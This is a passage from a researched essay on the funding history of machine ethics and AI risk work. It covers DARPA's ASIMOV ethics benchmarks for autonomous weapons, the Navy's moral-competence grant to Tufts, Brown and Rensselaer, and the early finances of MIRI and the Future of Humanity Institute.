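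DARPA compares ASIMOV's approach to the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is. An autonomous weapon might similarly reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable", two of the Defense Department's five ethical principles for AI. The others are "traceable", "reliable" and "governable". The contractors have to break each principle down into behaviour that a computer simulation can measure. ASIMOV does not build weapons or write software to control them.

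A government team then tests the benchmarks. In the first phase, it checks how many kinds of situation and weapon software each benchmark can assess, and how much a slight change in the situation affects the scores. The aim of the second phase, which was optional for DARPA, is a simpler version that keeps 90% of the coverage. A separate group advises on ethical, legal and social questions.

DARPA asked Congress for $5 million for ASIMOV in one year's budget and $22 million in the next, according to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024). The two requests total about 90 times Arkin's grant, though the amount DARPA spent may differ. By December 2024, DARPA had awarded contracts to seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales in Australia (DARPA,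 2024).

### Weapons makers and the definition of ethics

Three of the seven belong to companies that make weapons: Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. A philosopher whose team DARPA had turned down told The New Republic it was "kind of an Onion headline", a reference to the satirical newspaper, that Raytheon, now part of RTX, would work out the ethics of the weapons it was going to build. Asaro, who had not applied, answered "I mean, they do anyway" when the magazine asked whether he worried about contractors setting the ethical terms for their own weapons.

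The conflict of interest is real, because a company that helps write a test can favour the kind of system it sells. But DARPA took some precautions. Government staff evaluate the benchmarks independently, and in the first phase contractors had to test them on open-source software or on existing software whose workings are open to inspection. DARPA also promised to make the work public. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* reports that one contract went to a university team led by an ethicist, Deane-Peter Baker of New South Wales, with colleagues at Arizona State University.

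The New Republic also heard from several sources that DARPA had split the money into small, partial awards, and suggested that the agency's leaders might consider the research a dead end. But according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024), CoVar's award was worth $8 million. That is more than 25 times what Arkin received. DARPA's program manager, T. J. Klausutis, was open about the agency's doubts, saying, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

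Asaro's deeper objection was that ethics "isn't quantitative". A paper from New South Wales, which acknowledges US Defense Department money without naming ASIMOV, gives some support to this view. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, looked for a way to weigh the protection of one's own troops against proportionality during a simulation, without asking a person each time. They gave an autonomous weapon two made-up scenarios:

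| | Military advantage strong, proportionality poor | Military advantage weaker, proportionality good |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for protecting troops | 15 | 8 |
| Average score for proportionality | 4 | 10 |
| Total, first formula (simulation data only) | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Total, second formula (simulation data only) | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Total, third formula (with an expert's judgement) | 4.77 | 9.86 |

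A higher total means the scenario is more suitable for the weapon. The two formulas that used only data gave the higher total to the scenario with poor proportionality, while the formula that included an expert's judgement gave it to the other. Another problem is that the method gives less weight to quantities that hardly vary, because they don't help to tell situations apart, so casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. Akay and colleagues concluded that human judgement matters. They also assumed that someone had already found good measures for the ethical values, which is the task ASIMOV set its contractors.

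### ASIMOV in 2026

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) presents the most detailed result so far, a benchmark from a team that includes Kitware. The team thanks DARPA without mentioning ASIMOV, but the benchmark uses ASIMOV's five principles and readiness levels, so it very probably came out of that programme. The team broke the principles down into 135 things that a simulation can record, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

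The score has to be read together with its confidence. Suppose a drone faces three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, it scores 30, the lowest of the three difficulties, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67%, so anyone who compared only the scores would choose a drone that failed the easiest test over one that passed all three.

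Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark in 215 different set-ups on a simulated drone that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marked them. The drone usually completed its mission. It was also good at telling civilians from enemies, which Sharkey had thought the great obstacle, at least with simulated images. But it often marked targets that were close to civilians, even in easy conditions, and the team concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The drone lacked the kind of restraint that Arkin had built the governor to provide. It was running a simple search program, though, so the test showed that the benchmark can catch an obvious fault, but the benchmark has not yet been tried on a hard dilemma.

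CoVar also produced software under its contract. A CoVar press release (2026) describes the program, GEARS, which lets users design scenarios and examine the dilemmas in them. The release mentions GEARS in connection with new work on matching AI systems to the values of human decision-makers.

The 24 months in DARPA's plan were due to end around late 2026. It is unclear whether the agency went ahead with the second phase, and its *ASIMOV* page gives neither results nor an end date. The Pentagon may soon spend far more on the weapons themselves. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget proposal would raise funding for the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare from $226 million to $54 billion in a single year. The $54 billion is about 2,500 times the larger of DARPA's two requests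 for ASIMOV.

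## What did the Office of Naval Research get for its moral-competence money?

The Navy's award for moral reasoning in robots was worth more than 15 times as much per year as Arkin's Army contract. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) had started several years earlier with a report on the ethics of armed robots.

### Advice on armed robots

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2008) examined the risks of robots that could fight without a person controlling them. Patrick Lin and Keith Abney were philosophers at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), and George Bekey was a roboticist there. ONR sponsored the report through two awards, with award numbers from 2007 and 2008, and Cal Poly released it to the public in February 2009 (Cal Poly 2009).

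Lin and colleagues wanted to guide research on military robots, not delay it. Congress had ordered that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Yet the Defense Department's 25-year plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". Lin and colleagues thought this short-sighted. Public opposition had held up genetically modified food, and they expected it to hold up robots too if the military ignored the risks.

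Lin and colleagues adopted Arkin's standard that a robot should behave at least as ethically as a human soldier. They doubted that either of the usual ways of programming a robot would achieve this. Rules written in advance would fail in situations nobody had foreseen, and learning from experience works best with one clear goal, which robots in battle often lack. They suggested combining the two approaches to give a robot the character traits of a good soldier, an idea from virtue ethics, which puts good character before rules or results. Until someone worked out how to do that, programming the robot to obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement might be an acceptable substitute. Arkin was building his ethical governor on the same principle.

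The practical advice was cautious. The military should test robots for a long time and introduce them gradually, settle who is legally responsible for accidents, and tell the public more about its plans. Since robots could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, Lin and colleagues also listed ways to limit the damage:

- use lethal robots only inside a "kill box", a marked-off area for attacks
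- let robots attack only other machines or weapons
- give robots no means of self-defence, so that they can afford to hold their fire
- start with robots that have only non-lethal weapons

Lin and colleagues did not recommend a halt to research, because they thought most of the dangers were too distant to warrant one. That conclusion was convenient for the sponsor, but they also discussed the risk that the military would use work like theirs as a justification, a risk Arkin later listed too. They thought this would be easy to spot, though perhaps too late for anyone already harmed. They suggested that an organisation's spending on robot ethics was one sign of its commitment.

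By that measure, ONR soon looked committed. But its next large award paid for research on how people make moral judgements and how a robot might do the same, rather than for work following up the advice on kill boxes or legal responsibility.

### What the Navy asked for

In 2012 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) invited universities to compete for a grant on the "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition". The topic was part of *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*, ONR's MURI call for the 2013 financial year. The topic chief was Paul Bello, who directed ONR's cognitive science programme.

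Moral cognition is the thinking and feeling behind people's judgements of right and wrong. ONR wanted to add it to cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how the human mind represents and reasons about things. These models already dealt with space, time, uncertainty and other people's beliefs. The new versions were meant to make common-sense moral judgements and explain them.

Arkin had turned existing rules into constraints on a robot. ONR was more interested in cases where the rules, including those of warfare, leave several actions open. It suggested demonstrations in which some members of a team are hurt, such as one where a robot helps sailors control damage on a ship or helps evacuate casualties from the front line.

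ONR had an "intense interest" in whether people would trust a machine more if its judgments varied somewhat, as human judgments do, and it gave common-sense explanations, than if it strictly added up benefits and harms or strictly followed a list of what is permitted, required and forbidden. This interest is in tension with Arkin's argument that robots would follow the rules more consistently than people do.

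The Tufts award almost certainly came from this call. ONR had offered up to $1.5 million a year for five years, which is exactly what the team received, and Bello was in charge of both the call and the award. The Department of Defense's list of winners for the following year has no topic on morality.

*Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014) lists five universities that would share the money: Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale. The first three did most of the work, and Tufts's announcement, *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), describes the Georgetown and Yale members as consultants. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the project. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, studied human morality, and Selmer Bringsjord, who headed the cognitive science department at Rensselaer, worked on logic.

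### A program officer who published on moral machines

Bello did research in machine ethics himself and had worked with Bringsjord for years. In 2006, they and Konstantine Arkoudas published a method for using formal logic to build "ethically correct" robots.

In *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), Bello and Bringsjord asked other machine ethicists to pay more attention to psychology. They did not expect philosophers to agree soon on whether people have free will, what a person is, or what makes someone morally responsible. They proposed studying the everyday concepts that people use in moral judgements and modelling them in a cognitive architecture.

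ONR's call describes much the same programme. It covers research on everyday concepts of the self, other people, freedom and responsibility, and proposes to build the results into a cognitive architecture. The article was in an online philosophy archive by 1 October 2012, eight days before the deadline for white papers. Bringsjord then became one of the three main researchers on the winning team. His group at Rensselaer, the RAIR Lab, lists two papers he wrote with Bello and others from 2015, when the grant was running.

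Topic chiefs had most influence at the white-paper stage. The Department of Defense received 193 white papers and 43 full proposals for the 16 Army and Navy topics in that round (Department of Defense, 2013). That is about 12 white papers and fewer than three full proposals per topic, so most of the narrowing happened before the expert panel met.

Many research funders bar people from judging proposals by their recent co-authors. ONR has not published how it handled this case, and Bello may have left the decision on Bringsjord's proposal to others. Scheutz, not Bringsjord, led the winning team, and there is no evidence that a better team lost. Few people worked on computer models of moral judgement in 2012, and any official who knew the subject well enough to write the call would probably have known some of the applicants.

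The overlap is more useful for explaining why the Navy funded this subject at all. An official without Bello's interests might well have spent the money from ONR's cognitive science programme on memory or language. Bello had helped to develop the idea he was funding, unlike Ephraim Glinert, the Andersons' program officer at the NSF.

Bello also had to justify it to the military. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, the slides for a talk to European researchers in October 2013, he described existing work as "point solutions" that formalised regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He thought none of them had anything like general moral competence. He presented his research plan as a direct response to the Defense Department's new directive on autonomous weapons. But the department issued that directive in November 2012, a month after the white papers were due,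 so it could have prompted the call only if Bello knew it was coming.

### Norms, blame and layers of logic

Scheutz defined moral competence as roughly the ability to "learn, reason with, act upon, and talk about" the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. The project started from norms, which are a community's shared expectations about what people should and should not do. In an interview with Brown University's Kevin Stacey, Malle listed four things that a morally competent person can do:

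- know the norms of the community
- act in line with them
- notice and judge when other people break them
- talk about violations, for instance to justify one or apologise for it

Knowing the norms is harder than memorising a list, because they depend on the situation. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* gives the example of punching someone, which is acceptable only in certain roles or situations. People usually see at once which norms apply, often without thinking, but a robot would have to work this out from what it sees and hears.

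Malle's group began with human morality. They collected moral words from thesauruses, lists of basic English and everyday conversation, and started to turn Malle's theory of blame into something a computer could use. The theory covers what a person believed, wanted, intended and was obliged to do, and what would have happened if the person had acted differently. *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* (2013), a summary of Bello's talk by EUCog, the network that hosted it, reports that he thought machines needed a model of blame to understand what others think of their choices. Malle did not expect the project to produce a single moral algorithm, because he thought that human morality depends on many processes working together and that a robot's would too.

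Bringsjord's part was a hierarchy of reasoning systems, because a robot cannot stop to prove a theorem before every movement. Tufts University describes it on the project's page:

1. The fastest system only flags situations that raise an ethical question. Its design takes after UIMA, part of the software behind Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*
2. The next system combines logical deduction with analogy.
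3. The higher systems are slower and use richer logics, which can express such things as what someone believes or ought to do. They can produce a formal proof that an action is right, given the robot's principles.

Other software would translate people's English into these logics and turn the robot's proofs back into English, so that it could explain itself.

The universities illustrated the plan with a robot medic that is carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken leg. The fast system would flag the problem, and the slower ones would have to decide whether the robot should stop. If it stops, it finds that the Marine could bleed to death unless it pulls the leg straight, which would be extremely painful. The robot then has to work out whether it may cause that pain, and its orders to deliver the medicine settle neither this question nor whether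 to stop.

Scheutz's laboratory supplied the robot software, a cognitive architecture called DIARC that had existed since at least 2006. It connects separate programs for perception, language, beliefs, goals and movement. The team planned to add moral reasoning that could override an action the robot was about to take, as the ethical governor could. Unlike the governor, this reasoning could also affect which goals the robot adopted and what it said to people.

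### Two wounded soldiers and one health pack

The RAIR Lab tested part of Bringsjord's approach in a two-dimensional computer simulation. A team led by the roboticist Alan Winfield had shown that a robot with very simple ethical rules could hesitate between two people in danger and save neither. The lab built a similar problem, in which a robot had to give a health pack to every injured soldier but had only one pack for two soldiers.

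When the program detected that it could not meet both obligations, it first searched for an alternative, such as dividing the pack in half. If half a pack satisfied its obligations well enough, it chose that option. Otherwise it chose one of the soldiers.

This prevents the paralysis but does not settle whom to treat, the question a medic would find hardest. The team also worked in a simple simulated world, where the robot did not have to examine a real wound or judge whether half a pack would be enough.

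### Blaming robots for doing nothing

In the project's best-known study, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared people's moral judgements of humans and robots in the same situation. They ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total, and the paper won an award at the main conference on human-robot interaction.

They used a version of the trolley problem, a standard dilemma in moral philosophy. A runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners, but it can be switched to a side track, where it will kill one. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, and others that it was a repair robot. Participants then judged whether the choice was permissible, how wrong it was, and how much blame the repairman or robot deserved.

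Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one miner to save the others. They also blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought it was permissible for the human to switch the train, but blamed him more for switching it than for leaving it alone.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to make a robot moral by copying human norms. A robot that learned from these participants how a person should behave might leave the train alone, and they would blame it for doing so. ONR had wanted to know whether people would trust machines that judge as humans do. The experiment measured blame, not trust, but it suggests people may hold robots to a different standard.

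People's expectations also do not settle what the robot ought to do, and participants read a story rather than watching a machine let someone die. The finding about inaction seems to extend beyond one country. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that both Japanese and American participants blamed robots more when they failed to intervene in moral dilemmas, although the two groups differed somewhat in the extent to which they treated robots as moral agents.

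### A robot that says no

Gordon Briggs, who worked in Scheutz's laboratory, took on a more practical problem. Most robots refused an instruction only if they did not know how to carry it out or were unable to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, wanted a robot that could also refuse for social and moral reasons. They listed five questions that it should be able to answer before it accepts an instruction:

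1. Knowledge: do I know how to do this?
2. Capacity: am I physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can I do it right now?
4. Social role: does my relationship to this person oblige me to do it?
5. Permissibility: would it break a moral or social norm?

The last two questions come together in one rule, in which α is the robot and φ is the goal that the person wants it to achieve:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

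The robot adopts the goal if it is obligated to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. Obligations depend on who is speaking. A supervisor can give ordinary instructions, but only an administrator can give certain others. Permission to refuse comes from a single principle, that nobody has to do something that might harm someone, and the robot itself counts as someone.

The program first checked that the sentence was an instruction and that the robot knew how to carry it out, instead of simply going down the list of five questions. Then it applied the rule about obligation and permission. If the robot adopted the goal, the program checked whether the attempt had failed and, if so, why.

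Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao, the robot model the Andersons had used. A person told it to sit down and then to stand up, and it did both. The person then told it to walk forward while it was facing the edge of a surface. The instruction passed the moral check because the robot had no information about the edge yet. Its sonar then detected no support ahead, so the attempt failed, and the robot gave that as its reason.

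The person repeated the instruction. The robot had now stored the fact that there was no support ahead, and its program inferred that walking might harm the robot. This time it refused at the moral check and said that walking was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, which counted as an exception to the rule about edges. The robot walked when the person gave the instruction a third time.

In another demonstration, the robot refused an instruction because the speaker lacked the right authority over it. The Navy would need that ability, since a robot that obeyed anyone would be of little use on a warship.

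The demonstrations show that one program can refuse for several reasons and state the correct one, but they don't show much moral judgement. The robot had one moral principle, and the team had written its explanations by hand. It also accepted the promise without checking whether the person could catch it, so someone who wanted to damage the robot could have lied. Briggs and Scheutz called the work a proof of concept and had not yet tested it with ordinary users. They planned to have online participants rate the robot's answers, and to have people direct a Nao to knock down towers of soda cans.

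### How much of it was about war?

Bello played down weapons when he described the purpose of the research. He told Tucker that the Navy's systems would have much broader use in first response, search and rescue, and medicine. But he also said, "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table". In his slides, he similarly noted that moral problems arise throughout military operations, not only when someone uses lethal force.

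The universities differed in how much they talked about war. Malle's examples for Brown were a rescue robot that hears a child and an older adult crying under earthquake rubble, a medical robot whose patient begs for more morphine, and a self-driving car with a drunk owner. Rensselaer quoted Bringsjord as saying that no finite set of rules could anticipate every scenario "in the world of war", but Tufts's version of the quotation omits those last five words.

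The publications are a better guide to what the Navy paid for. The Tufts University page lists 50 different works, two of which came out before the grant. Sorted mainly by title, they divide up like this:

| Subject | Works |
|---|---|
| General questions about norms, moral judgement, language, learning and how people react to robots | 40 |
| Social robots, care, touch and relationships with robots | 8 |
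| Robots in space | 1 |
| A lethal drone strike | 1 |
| Search and rescue, or first response | 0 |

*AI in the Sky* (2017), the drone paper, is about how people judge human and machine decisions about a strike. No title mentions household chores, although one paper is about robots that help care for older adults. One of the general papers is on value alignment, which is closer to AI risk research.

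Titles are a rough guide, since a paper on how robots understand instructions could be useful in a kitchen or on an aircraft carrier. The Tufts list also leaves out most of Rensselaer's work, which used more military examples. Besides the case of the two wounded soldiers, the RAIR Lab studied how a robot could reason that it must not hurt an enemy prisoner, and how it should understand a commander who tells it where to find a medical kit if it needs one.

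Even so, the project produced very little about killing people and not much more about the rescue work that Bello emphasised. Most of it was general research on moral judgement and on how people and robots interact. ONR could use MURI money only for basic research.

The results could still be used in weapons. Trolley problems involve causing death, and Scheutz and Malle wrote that their results could inform requirements for robots with "the capacity to take or save lives". Noel Sharkey, who had criticised Arkin's project, told Tucker that helping robots to schedule care for wounded soldiers was a good use of the research. But he would find it "deeply troubling" if the military extended such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill. He also doubted that the project could produce a moral robot, because a robot "won't really care" and will only follow its designer's idea of ethics.

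That last objection matters less for the Navy's stated uses than it might seem, because a wounded sailor needs a robot that treats the right person first and can explain why, whether or not it cares. But a robot that follows its designer's idea of ethics is seriously limited in situations the designer did not foresee, and ONR had asked about those situations.

### After the grant

The five years of funding ended around 2019, the date of the last publications on the Tufts list. The team had promised to finish with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically while conditions changed and goals conflicted. The published demonstrations of the refusing robot and the health pack are far simpler. There is no public evidence that the Navy has used the software on a ship or in a rescue. The team also promised to release much of its software, and the RAIR Lab put online its simulation, two theorem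 provers and a program that translates simple English into logic.

At least one of the researchers went on to work at a Navy lab. By 2017 Briggs was a postdoctoral fellow at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, according to *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond*, his paper with Scheutz. He was still working on how machines should respond to indirect requests, such as a question that is really an order for coffee.

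Research on refusal also continued. In *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) brought together work on robots that reject commands and on whether a robot's protests affect people, and argued that the wording of a refusal matters. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz (2022) was still working on how robots should explain and justify their actions, which had been one of ONR's main requests in 2012.

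## Who paid for AI risk research before 2015?

When the Navy's award for moral reasoning in robots became public in May 2014, MIRI in California and FHI at Oxford were doing almost all of the research on catastrophic risk from AI, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Both depended on people who had made money from computers. MIRI ran on gifts and could choose its own work, while FHI was part of a university, and its founder complained that a shortage of such gifts forced it to do less important research.

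### An institute to build a superhuman machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The Atkinses provided its first money. In its tax filings, the institute said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began accepting donations in April 2001, after obtaining tax-exempt status. That summer it started developing Flare, a programming language for writing such an AI, but abandoned it in 2003. In April of that year, Yudkowsky wrote to supporters that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talent.

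Yudkowsky also changed his mind about the danger in these years. Some time between 2000 and 2003, he realised that a superhuman machine would not necessarily follow human morality. Peter Thiel's first matching drive opened in December 2005, about two years later at the earliest, so Thiel's money cannot have caused this change. (Campos and Schiff date the institute's own turn towards risk to 2005, which is closer to Thiel's arrival, but the idea was older.)

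In 2007 the institute's mission was still its original one, to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. In 2008 it supported OpenCog, a project to build such a machine under the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel, and a Google programme paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. The mission statement did not mention humanity's chances of survival until 2010. The 2013 version put research and raising awareness first and building such a machine last, to be done "as necessary".

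### Peter Thiel's matching money

In February 2005 MIRI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many technology investors lived. By the end of the year it had the support of Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. The drive reached that limit, so it raised $200,000 in two months, nearly twice what the NSF had granted the Andersons for two years. MIRI did not have to promise a prototype or a symposium in return. Thiel joined its board of advisors a few days before the drive closed.

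Thiel kept giving for many years. In 2011 a blogger who had no connection to the institute and had never donated to it went through its tax filings and concluded in a draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, that Thiel and a few other big donors had provided most of its revenue. SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time, and the finished analysis is called *SIAI* (2011). The filings don't list every gift, so it is hard to establish an exact total for Thiel from them. The blogger had to get the figure for Thiel's 2006 donation from the institute.

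Thiel also backed people who left MIRI. Michael Vassar, its president from 2009, stepped down in 2012 to start MetaMed, a company that sold personalised medical research to wealthy clients. Thiel put $500,000 into it, several times as much as he had offered in MIRI's first matching drive.

### Readers who became donors

MIRI became somewhat less dependent on one man as it gained other backers. By the end of 2010 it had another wealthy supporter, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. He and Edwin Evans, co-founder of Linc Global, offered to match donations up to $125,000 between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. For the next drive, in the summer of 2011, more than a dozen backers together put up the same amount. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists them, including the software company Quixey and Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder.

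MIRI found many of its supporters through Yudkowsky's writing. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion about rational thinking, and in 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter story in which Harry thinks like a scientist. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first heard of the institute through the story. This was an understandable way to raise money for a subject that had no university departments, because people who had read hundreds of pages by Yudkowsky could at least judge how he thought.

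These donors rarely asked for anything in particular. In 2010 MIRI invited supporters to pay for specific research papers, but they earmarked money for only two. Most of the other money raised went to general funds. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, described the results in a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. Several of the planned papers had appeared or were on their way, but with long delays. An outside author who had agreed to write one about philanthropy never delivered it, and MIRI's plan for reporting progress to donors had "failed badly". Shulman thought the institute had underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on the papers. Even so, MIRI's income rose in each of the next three years.

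### What MIRI did with the money

MIRI spent most of its money on people, though its salaries were modest. In February 2011, its staff told GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities, that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. MIRI also spent about $15,000 a month on visiting fellows, who lived together. They all received room and board, and some received another $1,500 a month. The salaries and the fellows accounted for about four-fifths of the roughly $500,000 that the staff said MIRI spent each year.

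The tax filings give a somewhat higher figure for 2010. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes data from American charities' tax returns, has these totals:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 |

Not all of this paid for research. Until 2012 MIRI ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on the future of technology. The conference roughly paid for itself, so it raised both income and spending but left little for other work. MIRI sold it in December 2012, which probably explains part of the drop in spending in 2013. Income didn't fall, and MIRI saved about $1 million that year. By the end of 2014 it had net assets of $2.2 million, enough for more than two years at that year's rate of spending.

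MIRI's finances had been less orderly in 2009, when it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, slightly more than Yudkowsky and Salamon together earned in a year. Amy Willey Labenz, who had joined as an intern two months earlier, uncovered the theft. At a university with a federal grant, checking for theft would have been the accounting office's job. MIRI put Labenz in charge of compliance by the end of the year and later recovered some of the money through legal action.

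### Did MIRI ask the government for money?

There is no sign that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received or applied for a government grant. Timelines Wiki, which follows the institute closely, mentions neither between 2000 and 2012. The major donors named on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page include Thiel's foundation, Tallinn, Evans and two software developers, Jed McCaleb and Loren Merritt. This does not rule out a failed application that left no public record.

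MIRI's strategy would in any case have been hard to fit into a grant proposal. In the 2011 discussion, Yudkowsky said he wanted to assemble a team to solve the basic problems of friendly AI "over however-many years" and then build it. Shulman said the team so far had two members, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Yudkowsky also doubted that persuading academics to take safety seriously would do much more than gain a little time.

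### James Martin's gift to Oxford

FHI began with a very small share of a much larger gift. In 2005 James Martin, a computer entrepreneur and author, gave the University of Oxford over £70 million for research on the problems of the coming century. It was the largest donation the university had received up to then. Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher at Oxford, learned of Martin's plans from a colleague, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's fundraising office.

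FHI staff liked to tell how Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors and won him over. But Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so the story is second-hand. The gift paid for a few people for three years.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who joined in January 2006 and stayed until the end, later wrote the institute's history. In Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, he argues that ordinary academic funders would not have started it, because they prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline. FHI had none of these. His figures for its income up to 2016 are as follows:

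| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Individual donors | before 2016 | £760,000 |

The first grant was less than 2% of Martin's gift. It averaged about £190,000 a year over seven years, enough to pay for two or three researchers at the costs FHI reported in 2014.

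### Three researchers and a European grant

In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The project examined the ethics and social effects of improving human beings by technical means. FHI and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, also at Oxford, handled the part on improving mental abilities such as memory. Sandberg says they produced the "deliverables" they owed while keeping some time for the questions they cared about most.

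Between November 2005 and July 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. In 2007 it held a workshop on copying a human brain into a computer. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one of several topics. FHI's staff had discussed the danger from AI for years, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

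### The remark about "less relevant" work

The best-known explanation for this comes from Bostrom, who wrote it in the same 2011 LessWrong discussion in which Shulman described MIRI's late papers. Sandberg quotes it in a footnote without naming Bostrom.

Shulman had recommended FHI to donors who wanted more research on AI risk. He estimated that it could hire a researcher for two years with about $200,000. Another participant objected that only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to work on AI risk, which meant that much less than half of any new money would go to that work. Shulman conceded that some of FHI's hires had done almost nothing relevant to human extinction. He guessed that FHI had to hire two or three people to get one researcher as useful as Sandberg or his colleague Toby Ord.

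Bostrom replied that FHI's work was scattered because it lacked enough unrestricted funds from private philanthropists. Its staff therefore had to "chase academic funding pots" and do "some work that is less relevant" to the problems they wanted to study. He thought it would be unfortunate if donors held that work against FHI. Asked how much of an unrestricted donation would go to highly relevant research, he answered "a high fraction" but gave no number.

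Bostrom was talking to possible donors, so it suited him to blame the lack of donations. Sandberg, who had nothing left to raise money for in 2024, gives much the same account, writing that FHI sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". He adds that researchers also had to fit in with the academic world around them, which more money would not have changed. People from outside FHI sat on the panels that appointed its staff, and they wanted to see publications that other academics could understand.

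Bostrom and Sandberg would probably have written about human enhancement even without a European grant, though perhaps less. In 1998 Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, a society for people who want to use technology to improve the human body and extend lifespan, and Sandberg belonged to the same circles.

Sandberg divides FHI's income up to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100% without ENHANCE, so he seems to have left out research grants. His figures therefore don't show how much of FHI's early work depended on them.

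### Why FHI turned to AI

If a lack of private money had kept FHI away from AI, one would expect the change to follow new money. The order of events was different:

- 2008: ENHANCE ends.
- 2009: Bostrom begins a book about threats to human survival. The chapter on AI soon outgrows the rest.
- January 2011: FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI and hands out an early draft of what has become a book about AI alone.
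- 2011: FHI secures its second round of money from the Martin School and hires Stuart Armstrong to work on AI safety.
- 2012: Daniel Dewey joins him, and the new Martin School money begins to arrive.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book, *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom had been writing the book for about two years when FHI secured the new money, so the money did not start the turn. He also made his remark about academic funding pots in 2011, when the turn was already under way. The end of the European grant may have helped by freeing people's time, although work on enhancement continued until about 2010.

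Progress in AI is another possible explanation for FHI's turn to AI. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* places the turn in the early 2010s, as the "AI winter", a period of little progress and low interest in the field, was easing. There were some signs of this by January 2011, when Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's conference. But the result in an image recognition contest that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks came in the autumn of 2012. Such progress can explain why FHI stayed with AI and why more people listened, but it can't easily explain why Bostrom's chapter grew in 2009.

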